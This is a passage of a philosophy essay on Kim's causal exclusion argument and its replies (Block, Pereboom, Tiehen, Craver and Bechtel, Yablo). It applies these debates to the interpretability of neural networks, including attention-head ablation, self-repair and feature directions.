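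Two causes in a neural network can be much more like two bullets. For example, two attention heads, A and B, might each add 3 to the score of the word "Paris", where any score of 2 or more makes "Paris" the output. The score is 6 with both heads working and 3 with either one missing, so the output is "Paris" in all three cases. Both of Bennett's conditionals are true, and neither is vacuous, because a researcher can *ablate* either head, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative. The two heads therefore overdetermine the output, but not the score of 6, which requires both.

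Head A and its own activations are not related in this way. A's output consists of its activations, so removing the output removes the activations too. If "head A" instead means the calculation that produces those activations, a researcher can remove it and put the same numbers in by hand. But the calculation is then an earlier step in the same causal chain, not a second, independent cause.

Researchers have found a messier pattern in trained models, which they call *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a language model and found that other layers compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) then ablated single attention heads in several models that are small by current standards.

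Each head adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A head's *direct effect* is how much its output adds to the score of the correct token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else responds to its absence, ablating it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

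Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair over a million tokens in Pythia-1B by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In this model and others, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted the correct token better with the head ablated.

Much of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup cause like the second gunman. Before it computes the scores, the model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, and ablating a head takes away 0.5. If the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the score ends at 9.69 instead of 9.5, though no other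 part has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to this rescaling.

Some of the remaining self-repair comes from parts that normally suppress an answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which three heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, copy a name to the output. Two later heads normally respond to this copying by making that name less likely, so when researchers ablate the three copying heads, these two suppress the name less. This explains 39% of the self-repair on the task. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that erase some of what earlier parts have written, and that erase less when those parts write less.

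A head that takes over only when another is missing is like a second gunman who fires only if the first doesn't. If the first fires, the second plays no part in the death, even though he would have killed the man on his own. Ablating the first head can't show whether the second was a backup of this kind or was already contributing enough by itself. To find out, researchers also have to measure what the second head contributes on an ordinary run, as *Copy Suppression* does for every later head.

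Bennett discusses a reverse case suggested by Martin Jones. Billy fires at the victim only if he sees Suzy fire, and otherwise fires into the air. Their bullets hit at the same moment, so the death looks overdetermined, but if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. In one of her replies, Bennett applies the test to a later pair of events, such as the arrivals of the two bullets. The same problem can arise with attention heads, because a later head's output often depends on an earlier head's. The test should therefore compare the outputs the two heads actually produced, not the mere presence of the heads.

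This makes ablation harder to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a change after an ablation reflects both the ablated part and the way the rest of the system responds. They compare this to an experiment on mice, in which activity on both sides of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. So an attention head may have been a cause of the output even if ablating it alone changes nothing.

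### Whether only the lowest level has causes

If a pain loses its causal power to the neurons that realize it, the neurons seem to lose theirs to biochemistry in the same way, and biochemistry to atoms. Block finds it hard to believe that only the lowest level of physics contains causes. Physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level, and if there isn't, every level would lose its causal power to the one below, so there would be no causes at any level.

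Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer using Kim's argument to claim that nobody can know whether cancer ever causes death until physicists establish whether there is a lowest level. He thinks this conclusion is absurd and blames the exclusion principle. He also distinguishes endless levels from sceptical fantasies, such as the idea that the world began five seconds ago, because physicists take endless levels seriously and our ordinary evidence that cancer kills would be just as good if they existed.

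Kim first replies that levels are different from orders. By *levels* he means levels of size, not of description. Socrates is on one level, his cells are on a lower one, and their molecules are lower still. *Orders* classify properties, and one thing can have properties of different orders. A sleeping pill has a chemical structure that causes sleep, which is a first-order property. It also has the second-order property of having some property that causes sleep. Similarly, Socrates has both his pain and the neural property it supervenes on, so even if the neural property excludes the pain, no causal power has drained from Socrates to his cells.

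Block accepts this but doesn't think it helps much. Socrates has biochemical and atomic properties too, so his pain could lose its causal power to his neural properties, those to his biochemical properties, and so on down, even though all the power would stay with Socrates. Kim admitted that one property of a thing might still exclude another.

His second reply is that the draining stops at *micro-based* properties. Something has a micro-based property when it consists entirely of non-overlapping parts that each have a certain property and together stand in a certain relation. A water molecule, for example, consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom bonded in a particular way, and it has causal powers that none of the atoms has. The arrangement of the atoms can't take those powers away, because being a water molecule just is having atoms in that arrangement. On this view, the neural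 property that a pain supervenes on is identical with an arrangement of molecules, which is identical with an arrangement of atoms. So the pain loses its causal power to the neural property, which keeps its own, and this would be true even if the identities continued down through endless levels.

Block asks what happens if one property has more than one composition. Jade can be either of two minerals. Kim usually answers by splitting the property, and any law about it, into two, as he does for pain in people and in octopuses. Splitting seems reasonable for jade, but not for rigidity. Atoms form a regular pattern in diamond and an irregular one in glass, yet the same laws of motion hold for rigid bodies of both kinds. Temperature also appears to have one realization in a gas and another in a solid. Block thinks Kim needs a reason to split these properties other than protecting the exclusion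 principle.

Kim has a better option than splitting rigidity into a separate property for each material. In both diamond and glass, the parts stay at fixed distances from one another. If a micro-based property can involve a relation among parts as general as this, then rigidity is micro-based and keeps its causal power. But if Kim allows such general relations, it is unclear which higher-level properties would still lose their causal power.

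### Directions, voltages and roles

A direction in activation space raises the same difficulty because it combines units in fixed proportions. In the small network, the sum h1 + h2 is one such direction, with a weight of 1 on each unit. The hidden values (1,0) and (0,1) both give a sum of 1.

Kim's definition of a micro-based property clearly covers the exact state (1,0), in which each of two units has a particular value. Whether it covers the sum of those values depends on which relations between the units count. If "their values add up to 1" counts, the sum is a micro-based property, with causal powers that neither unit has alone. If only exact values count, the sum splits into the separate states (1,0), (0,1) and, if a researcher sets the values by hand, infinitely many others such as (0.5, 0.5).

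The network itself does the adding, which is a good reason to count the sum as one property. The units g1 to g4 cannot respond differently to two states with the same sum, so these states have more in common than the two minerals called jade. The sum also gives the reductionist a better candidate for *the first pair differs* than the condition that h1 and h2 be unequal. On ordinary runs, h1 and h2 are unequal exactly when their sum is above 0. But if a researcher sets both to 1 while the second pair matches, Y is 0.02, a "no", because the sum is 2, even though h1 and h2 are equal.

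A unit that received only h1 would still respond differently to (1,0) and (0,1). In a language model, many later parts read the same layer, each with its own weights, so two states that have the same effect on one part may have different effects on another. Whether a direction counts as a single property therefore depends on which parts read it and how.

Different chips and number formats can store the same activation as different patterns of voltages, so an activation can also have several compositions. Anyone who splits the sum h1 + h2 because it has several compositions should split the activation for the same reason, and the activation's causal power then drains to the voltages. The exclusion principle therefore gives no reason to treat weights and activations as the network's only real causes.

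Kim's reply helps least with properties defined only by a role, because he takes a name like "pain" to refer to whatever fills the role in each case. Suppose we define a model's "refusal feature" as whatever internal activity makes it refuse requests. That might be a single direction in one model and several directions in another. Saying that a model refused because its refusal feature was active is then like saying that a pill worked because it had some property that causes sleep. The explanation may be true, and it rules out a refusal by a separate filter outside the model, but it doesn't identify what inside the model had the effect. Citing the model's activity along a particular direction is more informative, if researchers can identify that direction without mentioning refusal. They could then test the explanation by changing the activity along that direction and checking whether the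 model still refuses.

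## The constitution reply

Kim holds that a property defined only by its role has no causal power apart from that of whatever fills the role. The philosopher Derk Pereboom agrees and concludes that a mental property can't be just a role. He thinks a belief is a structure with causal powers of its own. Physical particles make up the structure, and their powers make up its powers, but the belief is not identical with the particles and does not compete with them as a cause.

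Pereboom and Kornblith (1991), in *The metaphysics of irreducibility*, argued that the original reasons for giving up reductionism were still good. Pereboom developed the constitution view in a 2002 article and in a book, *Consciousness and the Prospects of Physicalism* (Pereboom 2011). In an encyclopedia entry, *Nonreductive Physicalism* (Pereboom 2005), he compares a belief to a type of rotary engine. The engine's parts must be stiff enough, have certain shapes, and fit together in a certain way. These requirements concern the engine's internal structure, not its role in a car, and parts made of different materials can meet them. Similarly, the belief that cats are nearby might have the same structure in dogs and people, and perhaps also in a silicon system that copied the connections between a person's neurons.

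This brings Pereboom closer to Kim than it may seem. If the relation among the parts can be general enough to hold among neurons and also among pieces of silicon, Pereboom's structures count as micro-based properties, which Kim thinks keep their causal power. But Kim also thinks that whatever power a belief has on a particular occasion is identical to the power of its physical realizer, and Pereboom denies this.

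### The same state, made up differently

Pereboom's definition of constitution has three conditions. A lower-level thing x constitutes a higher-level thing y at a given time if:

- y is made up of x, and at some level the two have the same parts;
- x could not exist at that time without making up y in this way;
- y could exist at that time without being made up of x.

The carbon atoms in a diamond, arranged exactly as they are, seem to meet all three. They make up the diamond, and they couldn't be arranged that way without there being a diamond. But if one of the atoms had been a different carbon atom, the same diamond would still have existed.

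The third condition rules out identity, because nothing can exist without itself. To argue that mental states meet it, Pereboom considers a particular belief and the particular brain state that realizes it. The person could have had the same belief if a few of the nerve pathways involved had been different. Pereboom leaves open whether this would have been a different neural state, but it would have involved different particles, so the belief could have existed without the particles that actually made it up. Different particles would have had different individual causal powers, so he concludes that the belief's powers are not identical with those of the particles either. According to Ball's *Critical Notice*, Pereboom separates the belief from the neural state by considering a larger change, in which a silicon prosthesis replaces some brain tissue. The belief's causal powers might survive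 this change, but those of the original neural state would not.

This argument requires more than multiple realizability usually provides. The two realizers in the small network, (1,0) and (0,1), show only that the general property is not identical with either. Pereboom needs the *same occurrence* of the difference to have been possible in the other form. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether inputs of (0,1,1,1) instead of (1,0,1,1) would have given the same occurrence or another one of the same kind. The argument is more convincing for an activation and the electrons that store it on a chip. If one electron had been a different electron, it is natural to say that the activation would have been the same, but the collection of electrons would not.

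### Why Pereboom thinks constitution prevents competition

Suppose Jerry feeds his cat because of what he believes and wants. The particles that make up his beliefs and desires also cause the particle movements that make up the feeding. Kim accepts that these causes would not compete if Jerry's mental state were identical to the state of the particles. Pereboom asks what identity would add if the particles already make up the mental state.

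The mental state and the particle state coincide, meaning that they now consist of the same material. If they were identical, they would also coincide at every other time and in every other possible situation. But it is hard to see how those further facts could matter to Jerry's feeding the cat now. Perhaps his desire could have included a few other neurons, but that doesn't give it causal power that competes with the power of the particles that actually make it up. So Pereboom argues that if identity prevents competition, present coincidence should prevent it too.

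Kim can answer that identity prevents competition for the simpler reason that it leaves only one cause. His exclusion principle depends on the number of causes, and two coinciding causes are still two, so Pereboom has to restrict the principle. Constitution removes the worry that both causes are present by chance, since it is no surprise to find a diamond where its atoms are, but it doesn't answer someone who prefers fewer causes. Like Bennett, Pereboom relies on the point that the particles could not have been in that state without making up Jerry's desire, though Ball reports that Pereboom accepts the word "overdetermination" and denies only that it is a problem here.

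Kim also objected that a mental state with physical effects would be *emergent*, a new property that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of the particles and their arrangement. Pereboom accepts that Jerry's desire has physical effects, because it causes the feeding, which is made up of particles. He thinks this would be radical only if the desire changed the laws the particles follow, which his view doesn't require. In the small network, every unit still does the same arithmetic even if *the first pair differs* causes Y to be 0.01.

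### Whether the higher-level state inherits its powers

In 1992 Kim proposed a principle of *causal inheritance*: if a physical state realizes a pain on some occasion, that pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. In 1998 he also allowed that the pain might have only some of them. On both versions, the pain has no power that the physical state lacks. Pereboom rejects both because he thinks the powers of the physical state make up the pain's powers without being identical with any of them.

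Baysan (2016), in *An argument for power inheritance*, objects that Pereboom assumes this from the start. That is a little unfair, since Pereboom does argue that the powers could have been made up differently, but the argument works only for someone who already thinks the same power could survive the change. Baysan also offers an independent argument for the weaker version of inheritance:

1. Anyone whose C-fibres fire, in the right surroundings, is in pain as a matter of natural law.
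2. Properties have causal powers only through the things that have the properties. The shape of a knife doesn't cut bread, but knives do.
3. So a property has a certain power just when, by natural law, everything with that property has the power.
4. Everyone in pain has the power to cry.
5. So everyone whose C-fibres fire in the right surroundings has the power to cry, and C-fibre firing has that power too.

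The same steps apply to any other power of pain and to any other realizer.

Pereboom could accept all of this. "The power to cry" names a kind of power, and he can agree that the pain and the C-fibres both give a person a power of that kind. He claims that the pain's power on this occasion is not identical to the C-fibres' power. Baysan's steps would also work for a dualist who thought that a law of nature attaches pain to C-fibre firing and that only the pain makes people cry. The third step would still imply that C-fibre firing has the power to cry. So we can't infer from this kind of inheritance which of the two does the causing, or whether there are two causes.

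### Whether the view is physicalist, and what "made up of" means

In *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, Melnyk (2008) argued that Pereboom's earlier version did no better than other attempts at a nonreductive physicalism. In *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism*, Melnyk (2014) asked whether the later version, if true, would amount to physicalism, leaving aside whether it is true.

Melnyk imagines two physical states that are exactly alike, in exactly similar surroundings, under the same physical laws. Each makes up a different type of mental state, say a pain and an itch. This case violates supervenience, but Pereboom's definition allows it. The definition requires that *this* physical state could not exist without *this* mental state, but it doesn't require another physical state of the same kind to make up a mental state of the same kind.

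Pereboom concedes that constitution alone doesn't guarantee supervenience. He thinks constitution is enough for physicalism if, in addition, no fundamental laws of nature produce mental states from physical ones. Melnyk replies that mental properties might be scattered over physical systems at random, in which case there would be no such laws but supervenience would still fail. In the encyclopedia entry, Pereboom does hold that the same physical conditions necessitate the same higher-level properties, but Melnyk's complaint is that this should follow from the account of constitution.

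It does follow in Melnyk's own account. Like Kim, he defines a mental state by its role, and he says that a physical state realizes it when the physical laws ensure that the physical state plays that role. So anything physically the same, in the same circumstances, has the same mental state. The drawback is that this account relies on roles again, which Pereboom wanted to avoid, though Melnyk allows that a condition on internal structure could replace the usual causes and effects.

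This objection weakens Pereboom's claim to be a physicalist more than it weakens his reply to Kim. The reply needs only that on a given occasion the physical state makes up the mental one and can't exist without it. For a neural network the gap hardly matters, because the arithmetic guarantees that if two runs have the same hidden values, h1 and h2 are equal in both runs or in neither.

Melnyk also finds "made up of" obscure. Pereboom leaves the core of the relation undefined, saying only that it holds between something less fundamental and something more fundamental, that nothing is made up of itself, and that two things can't make up each other. Melnyk points out that physics contains no such relation. A physicist who says that a water molecule is made up of atoms can mean that it *is* those atoms bonded in a certain way, which uses identity and needs no new relation.

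Pereboom answers in the book that people understand perfectly well what it means for a diamond to be made up of carbon atoms. In a later chapter, Pereboom (2016) traces the charge of obscurity to the rationalist assumption that an account of how levels are related may use only conceptual analysis and logical relations such as identity. He considers this assumption unfounded. He is right that every theory leaves some terms undefined. But his theory relies on the undefined term to explain why two causes don't compete, and knowing that a diamond is made up of atoms doesn't tell us whether its power to scratch glass is something in addition to the atoms' powers.

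### One state described in two ways

In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen accepts Pereboom's comparison with statues and clay but holds that constitution is identity. He thinks of causes as *tropes*, which are particular cases of properties, such as the redness of one tomato. On his view, each pain is identical with some physical trope, so there is no second cause to exclude. But pain in general is the class of all pains, which contains tropes of several physical types, so it isn't identical with any one of those types.

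Tiehen then has to explain how the same pain could have been made up differently. He uses David Lewis's *counterpart theory*, which treats a claim about what could have happened to a thing as a claim about its counterparts, the things in other possible situations that are similar enough to it. Which similarities count depends on how we describe the thing. "This diamond could have had one different atom" is true, because another diamond with nearly the same atoms counts as a counterpart. "This collection of atoms could have had one different atom" is false, even though it is about the same object, because a collection's counterparts must have exactly the same atoms. Tiehen says the same of "this pain" and "this physical state", so the difference in what could have happened to them doesn't show that they are distinct.

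Ball describes a difficulty for Pereboom that makes this attractive. If a mental power and a physical power coincide completely, Pereboom has to explain why one could survive a silicon prosthesis and the other couldn't. Some philosophers answer the similar question about statues by appealing to human conventions. Pereboom can't say this about minds, because mental powers would then depend on people's mental acts, which already require mental powers. Bennett has proposed another answer for objects, that a separate thing exists for every way of dividing the features in a place into essential and accidental ones. If the same held for causal powers, some of them could survive only on a Tuesday. Ball objects that the mental would then no longer be excluded, but would be just one of countless causes of the same action. He concludes that Pereboom's view is incomplete, not that it is false.

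For circuits, the appeal to convention isn't circular, because the researchers who set the conventions have minds regardless of what the network does. They could agree that a circuit remains the same circuit when someone copies the model to another chip. But the difference between the circuit and its physical state would then come from their agreement rather than from anything in the machine, which is close to what Tiehen proposes.

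Tiehen's solution has drawbacks too. Critics say it shows that a pain causes things, but not that it causes them by virtue of being a pain. Tiehen replies that no trope causes anything by virtue of the class it belongs to; its nature explains both why it belongs to the class and why it has its effects. Schneider argues that only a reductionist can identify particular mental states with physical ones. If so, Tiehen has conceded reductionism to Kim.

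Tiehen resists by rejecting causal inheritance, though for a different reason than Pereboom's. Suppose pain has two realizers, P1 and P2, and only P2 can cause sleep loss. Tiehen says that a pain realized by P1 also has a power to cause sleep loss, which it would exercise if P2 realized it. In Sydney Shoemaker's similar example, a plastic knife has the power to cut wood if it is made of steel. The P1 state itself has no such power, because no P2 state is physically similar enough to it to count as its counterpart. So all pains share certain powers even though their realizers do not.

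The same reasoning could be used to unify any kinds of things. Suppose an "applegator" is anything that is either an apple or an alligator. An apple would then have the power to devour people, which it would exercise if an alligator realized it. Tiehen blocks this result by allowing only natural kinds to have causal powers. He doesn't analyze what a natural kind is, but he takes the success of psychology as evidence that pain is one. Someone applying his view to a trained network would likewise have to show that a class of internal states supports reliable generalizations before claiming that the class has causal powers of its own.

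### Parts and wholes in a mechanism

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use constitution for a different purpose: to explain what biologists mean when they say that a part affects the whole it belongs to, or that the whole affects its part. On their account, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component of a mechanism for something the other does. The retina, for example, is a component of the mechanism by which the eye turns light into nerve signals. Rod cells are components of the retina, and light-absorbing molecules are components of the rod cells. Being smaller isn't enough to put something at a lower level. A virus that infects an elephant raises no puzzle about causation between levels, because the virus isn't one of the elephant's working parts.

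Craver and Bechtel argue that a component and its mechanism can't be cause and effect. Causes are usually distinct from their effects, but a mechanism overlaps its own parts. They quote Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause one to speak its first half. Causation also usually runs one way, as the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow but not the reverse. But a change in a mechanism always involves a change in some part, and a change in the parts can be a change in the mechanism. They admit that none of these arguments is decisive.

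Craver and Bechtel say that apparent causation between levels is ordinary causation at one level combined with constitution. In Jerry's case, Pereboom says that the desire causes the particle movements in the feeding. Craver and Bechtel would say that the desire causes the feeding and that the movements make up the feeding, with no further causal relation between the desire and the movements.

None of this refutes Kim. Craver and Bechtel assume that whole mechanisms have effects, and they don't claim that a mechanism has any power beyond those of its organized parts. A follower of Kim could accept their account of levels and still insist that all causation is among the parts. Their account is still useful for experiments on networks, because it separates two things a researcher does at once when switching off a part.

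In the small network, h1 and h2 together form a mechanism that compares the first two inputs. If a researcher silences h1 on the input (1,0,1,1) by setting it to 0, the pair goes from (1,0) to (0,0), which represents a match. Because h2 is already 0, setting h1 to 0 constitutes the whole change in the comparison, rather than causing that change at a later step. The change then causes g1 and g3 to fall from 1 to 0, Y to fall from 0.01 to 0, and the answer to become "yes".

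The copying circuit made of two attention heads works the same way. When a researcher ablates the first head, the circuit is broken because it has lost a working part. The second head then receives different information and may no longer copy the right word. Someone who says that losing the head caused the circuit to break, and that the broken circuit then caused the wrong word, counts one causal step too many. Any self-repair elsewhere in the model is a real causal effect, because other parts respond to the change.

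Craver and Bechtel treat such an experiment as only provisional evidence that something is a component. Cutting the power to a chip stops every circuit running on it, but the power supply isn't part of the copying circuit. Silencing can also miss a real component. On the input (0,1,1,1), h1 is already 0, so silencing it changes nothing, even though it is still part of the comparison.

Researchers also work in the other direction, changing a whole mechanism's input and observing its parts. If x1 changes from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 0, the comparison goes from "different" to "same" and h1 goes from 1 to 0. The input caused the change in h1, and that change constitutes the change in the comparison rather than being caused by it. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes both kinds of experiment as mixtures of causation and constitution, and criticizes Craver's earlier work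 for treating the relation between part and whole as constitution alone. *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* accepts the division into a causal and a non-causal component but argues that the account needs changes before it can cover apparent causation from whole to part. Nobody can change the comparison while keeping h1 and h2 fixed, which is a problem for theories that define causes by interventions.

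## The determinable-determinate reply

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a pain is related to its realizer as a colour is to a shade, so the two don't compete as causes. When a visitor notices a red wall, it would be odd to say that the wall's redness and its exact shade compete as causes. The wall can't change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, just as the comparison in the small network can't change unless h1 or h2 does. Pereboom left "made up of" undefined, but Yablo's relation has a definition, which makes it easier to check whether minds and networks fit it.

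### Red and scarlet

Red is a *determinable*, and scarlet is one of its *determinates*, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. The logician W. E. Johnson introduced these terms in 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, the relation usually has these features, among others:

- The determinate entails the determinable, but not the reverse. Anything scarlet must be red, but a red thing may be crimson.
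- The determinate is not the determinable plus something unrelated. "Red and round" is more specific than "red", but being round is not a way of being red.
- Determinates at the same level of specificity exclude each other. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over at the same time.
- Such determinates differ in respect of the determinable. Scarlet and crimson differ in colour.

The labels are relative, since a determinable such as red is also a determinate of *coloured*. The determinates of a determinable must also have something in common. John Searle gave the example of yellow, which is more specific than "yellow or angry" but isn't a determinate of it, because yellow things and angry things need not share anything. Some of these features may have exceptions. David Armstrong pointed out that a sauce can be both sour and sweet, though these seem to be two determinates of taste.

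Johnson's relation held between concepts, but Yablo wanted one that held between properties, regardless of anyone's concepts. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, recounts Yablo's example of an object with a temperature of 95 °C. The object's exact microphysical state guarantees that temperature, though nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of temperature. Yablo needs a relation between properties because nobody can work out from the meaning of "pain" which brain states are ways of being in pain.

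### Yablo's argument

Yablo imagines Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. His argument, as most philosophers have understood it, goes like this:

1. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck.
2. Red is not identical with scarlet, so if the exclusion principle applied to them, the triangle's redness did not cause the peck.
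3. That is absurd, since Sophie pecks at things because they are red. So the exclusion principle does not apply to determinables and their determinates.
4. Mental properties supervene on physical properties and are multiply realizable. So a realizer entails the mental property, but the mental property does not entail that realizer.
5. The realizer is therefore a specific way of having the mental property, as scarlet is a specific way of being red.
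6. So a mental property does not compete with its realizer as a cause.

The weakest step is the one from one-way entailment to "a specific way". Yablo admits that one-way entailment isn't enough for determination, because "red and round" entails "red" without determining it. He presents the claim about minds as a conjecture. Aoyama, in *Determination in Yablo*, describes a contrast that shows what else Yablo needs. If a brain state infallibly brings about a pain as something further, the pain *emerges* from it. If some of what it takes to be in the brain state is already what it takes to be in pain, the pain is *immanent* in it. The brain state entails the pain in both cases, but only immanence resembles the relation between scarlet and red. Aoyama finds the idea of immanence unclear as it stands.

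### What Sophie shows about causes

Carl Gillett, Bradley Rives and Sven Walter think the pigeon example is about explanations rather than causes. "Because it was red" helps someone who wants to predict what Sophie will peck next, but they hold that the scarlet caused her to peck. Gillett and Rives also deny that there is any property of being red in addition to the exact shades. We already need the shades to account for what coloured things do, so they see no reason to posit another property.

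Tim Crane likewise sees nothing absurd in most properties having no effects. Bacchini (2011) thinks two points still count in Yablo's favour. First, every property seems open to further specification, so there may be no most specific property to hold all the causal power. This is close to Block's worry that causal power drains away if there is no lowest level. Second, a completely specific property includes details irrelevant to the effect. If redness is more relevant to the peck than the exact shade is, the exclusion principle might rule out the shade instead.

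Kim could give a less drastic answer. Cynthia and Graham MacDonald, who compared minds to determinables before Yablo did, held that red and scarlet are different properties but that the triangle's redness on this occasion is the same thing as its being scarlet. If so, the peck had only one cause, and Sophie is no counterexample to the exclusion principle. Kim wrote in 1993 that someone's stroll and his leisurely stroll are different events but "not entirely distinct", because the leisurely stroll includes the stroll. If Kim's principle concerns only causes that are entirely distinct, he needs to show that a pain and its realizer are entirely distinct, and showing that they aren't identical is not enough.

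Harbecke argues that Yablo meant the colours only as a helpful comparison and that his real theory is about events. For Yablo, the *essence* of an event is a set of features it could not have occurred without. Suppose Mary speeds home. Her speeding home had to be fast, but her driving home could have been slow. The essence of the speeding therefore includes the essence of the driving and more. The two events happened at the same place, time and speed, and they differ only in what could have been true of them. Harbecke concludes that neither can take over the other's causal role, because that role is also its own.

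This is very close to Pereboom's argument from coincidence, and Tiehen's suggestion that there is one thing under two descriptions is just as tempting here. Harbecke raises another difficulty. If the features essential to a pain are mental, the physical event contains mental features, which looks like dualism. If they are all physical, the pain is just a less detailed physical event. If they are neither, "mental" and "physical" are only labels. Aoyama accepts something like the second option and calls a mental event "flexibly physical", meaning that it could have had a different physical realizer.

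It is not a problem for a circuit to be a less detailed physical event, because *the first pair differs* was always meant to be a less detailed fact about the network's values. Harbecke's difficulty is more serious for anyone who wants to say that a feature's content, and not only its activity, causes the output.

### Whether minds fit the definition

Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, gives a stricter account of determination and argues that mental and physical properties don't satisfy it. On her account, a determinate has all the constituents of its determinable and some others. For example, an equilateral triangle is closed, flat and three-sided, like every triangle, but also has equal sides. Content is an essential constituent of a belief, so a brain state could be a determinate of the belief only if it had content as a constituent too. Worley denies that physical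 properties do. She argues that they aren't determinates of mental properties whether we identify each particular mental state with a physical one or treat mental states as dispositions.

Jessica Wilson, Yablo's main defender on this point, replies that the content could be present in the brain state as a set of causal powers, even if nobody describing the brain would call it "content". Worley's account is also doubtful, since it seems to make an equilateral triangle a triangle plus something else, and determinates aren't supposed to work that way.

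The small network supports Worley's view, at least about content. The hidden values don't even entail the content, since the same values could represent faces or arrows. Together with facts about what the inputs stand for, the values do entail the content, but Wilson's reply still fails because the hidden values have the same powers inside the network whichever content they have.

Douglas Ehring and Sven Walter object that two shades of red differ in colour, whereas two realizers of a pain need not differ in how the pain feels. Eric Funkhouser adds that a mental state that is completely specific in mental respects should have no further determinates. A particular migraine, for example, doesn't seem to be an unspecific pain that its physical realizer makes more specific.

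Wilson answers with the example of colours that have the same hue, saturation and brightness but differ physically. She thinks that colour can have physical dimensions as well as those three, and that which dimensions count depends on the science. As *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) explains her view, two people could feel exactly the same pain, and neuroscientists could still distinguish two determinates of it. This view is consistent, but if any difference in how the brain realizes a pain counts as a difference in respect of pain, the requirement that determinates differ in that respect no longer rules out much.

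The same 2025 article proposes reversing Yablo's view, so that feelings are the determinates and physical properties are the determinables. That would explain why someone who knew all the physical facts about seeing red still wouldn't know what it is like, just as knowing that a shape is triangular doesn't tell you that it is isosceles. The article claims that this view protects against exclusion in the same way as Yablo's. But a determinable can have different determinates, as red things can be scarlet or crimson, so one physical property could presumably come with different feelings. Feelings would then not supervene on physical properties as people usually understand them.

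*The first pair differs* passes Ehring's test more easily than pain does. On ordinary runs, h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2, so the hidden values (1,0) mean that x1 is larger by 1, and (0,1) that x2 is. These are two ways of differing, in opposite directions. If we allow other numbers as inputs, there are several levels of specificity, as there are with coloured, red and scarlet. *The first pair differs* has *the first pair differs by 1* as a determinate, which has (1,0) and (0,1) as determinates. The two hidden states exclude each other, and each entails that the pair differs.

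But we have to hold the weights fixed, because (2,0) is a difference of 1 in the network with doubled weights and a difference of 2 in the original. *The first pair matches* isn't a determinable of hidden values, since (0,0) is the only value it can have on an ordinary run.

### Cox's conditions and a layer with many features

Cox argues in *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) that the relation between mental and physical properties fails three conditions that determination must meet:

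- Determinates of the same determinable are incompatible.
- No property is a determinate of more than one determinable.
- A determinable and its determinates fall under the same series of scope inclusions, as scarlet falls within red and red within coloured.

Harbecke gives a reason to think that incompatibility fails. A person could apparently have two neural states at once, each enough for the same mental state. Similarly, a language model may represent the same concept in several layers, and more than one of these representations could be active at once. Yablo's defender can answer that the realizer is the whole state of the brain or the model, and only one whole state can be present at a time. But a whole state realizes many things, which makes it harder to satisfy the condition that nothing is a determinate of more than one determinable.

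That condition goes back to Johnson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* quotes him as saying that any given determinate belongs to only one determinable. We can't take this quite literally, because scarlet is a determinate of both red and coloured. It must mean that a determinate can't belong to two separate series.

Cox was writing about minds, but the objection extends to a large model, where one list of activations fixes the values of many features. In an invented example, a layer has two units. The sum of their activations represents whether a text is in French, and the first activation minus the second represents whether the text contains a question. A feature counts as active if its value is above 1.

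| Activations | French (sum) | Question (difference) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 4, active | 2, active |
| (1,3) | 4, active | −2, inactive |
| (1,−1) | 0, inactive | 2, active |

The activations (3,1) entail that both features are active, but neither feature being active entails that the other is. If (3,1) is a specific way for the French feature to be active, it is also a specific way for the question feature to be active, so Cox's condition fails.

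One might reply that ordinary determinables overlap too. A square is both a specific kind of rectangle and a specific kind of rhombus, though some rectangles aren't rhombuses and some rhombuses aren't rectangles. This raises no problem, because rectangles and rhombuses are both shapes. Perhaps the two features also belong to a single series, whose highest determinable is having some activations in that layer. Funkhouser's model of determination lends this idea some support. He treats a determinable as a region in a space whose dimensions are the ways its instances can vary, and a determinate as a smaller region or a point within it. In the layer, each active feature is a region, and (3,1) is a point where the two regions overlap.

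But Funkhouser finds the dimensions by asking how instances can differ with respect to the determinable. The activations (3,1) and (1,3) both give the French feature a value of 4, so they don't differ in how French the text is. By that test, the French feature has one dimension, its value, and its determinates are exact values such as 4. The full list (3,1) then amounts to "French is 4 and question is 2", which isn't a determinate of either feature, just as "scarlet and round" isn't a determinate of either red or round.

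Another reply could draw on Max Kistler's argument that the temperature and pressure of a gas at fixed volume are two determinables of the same states of molecular motion. If he is right, Cox's condition is too strict. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* points out that it is controversial whether microphysical properties can be determinates of large-scale ones, so the example assumes part of what is in dispute.

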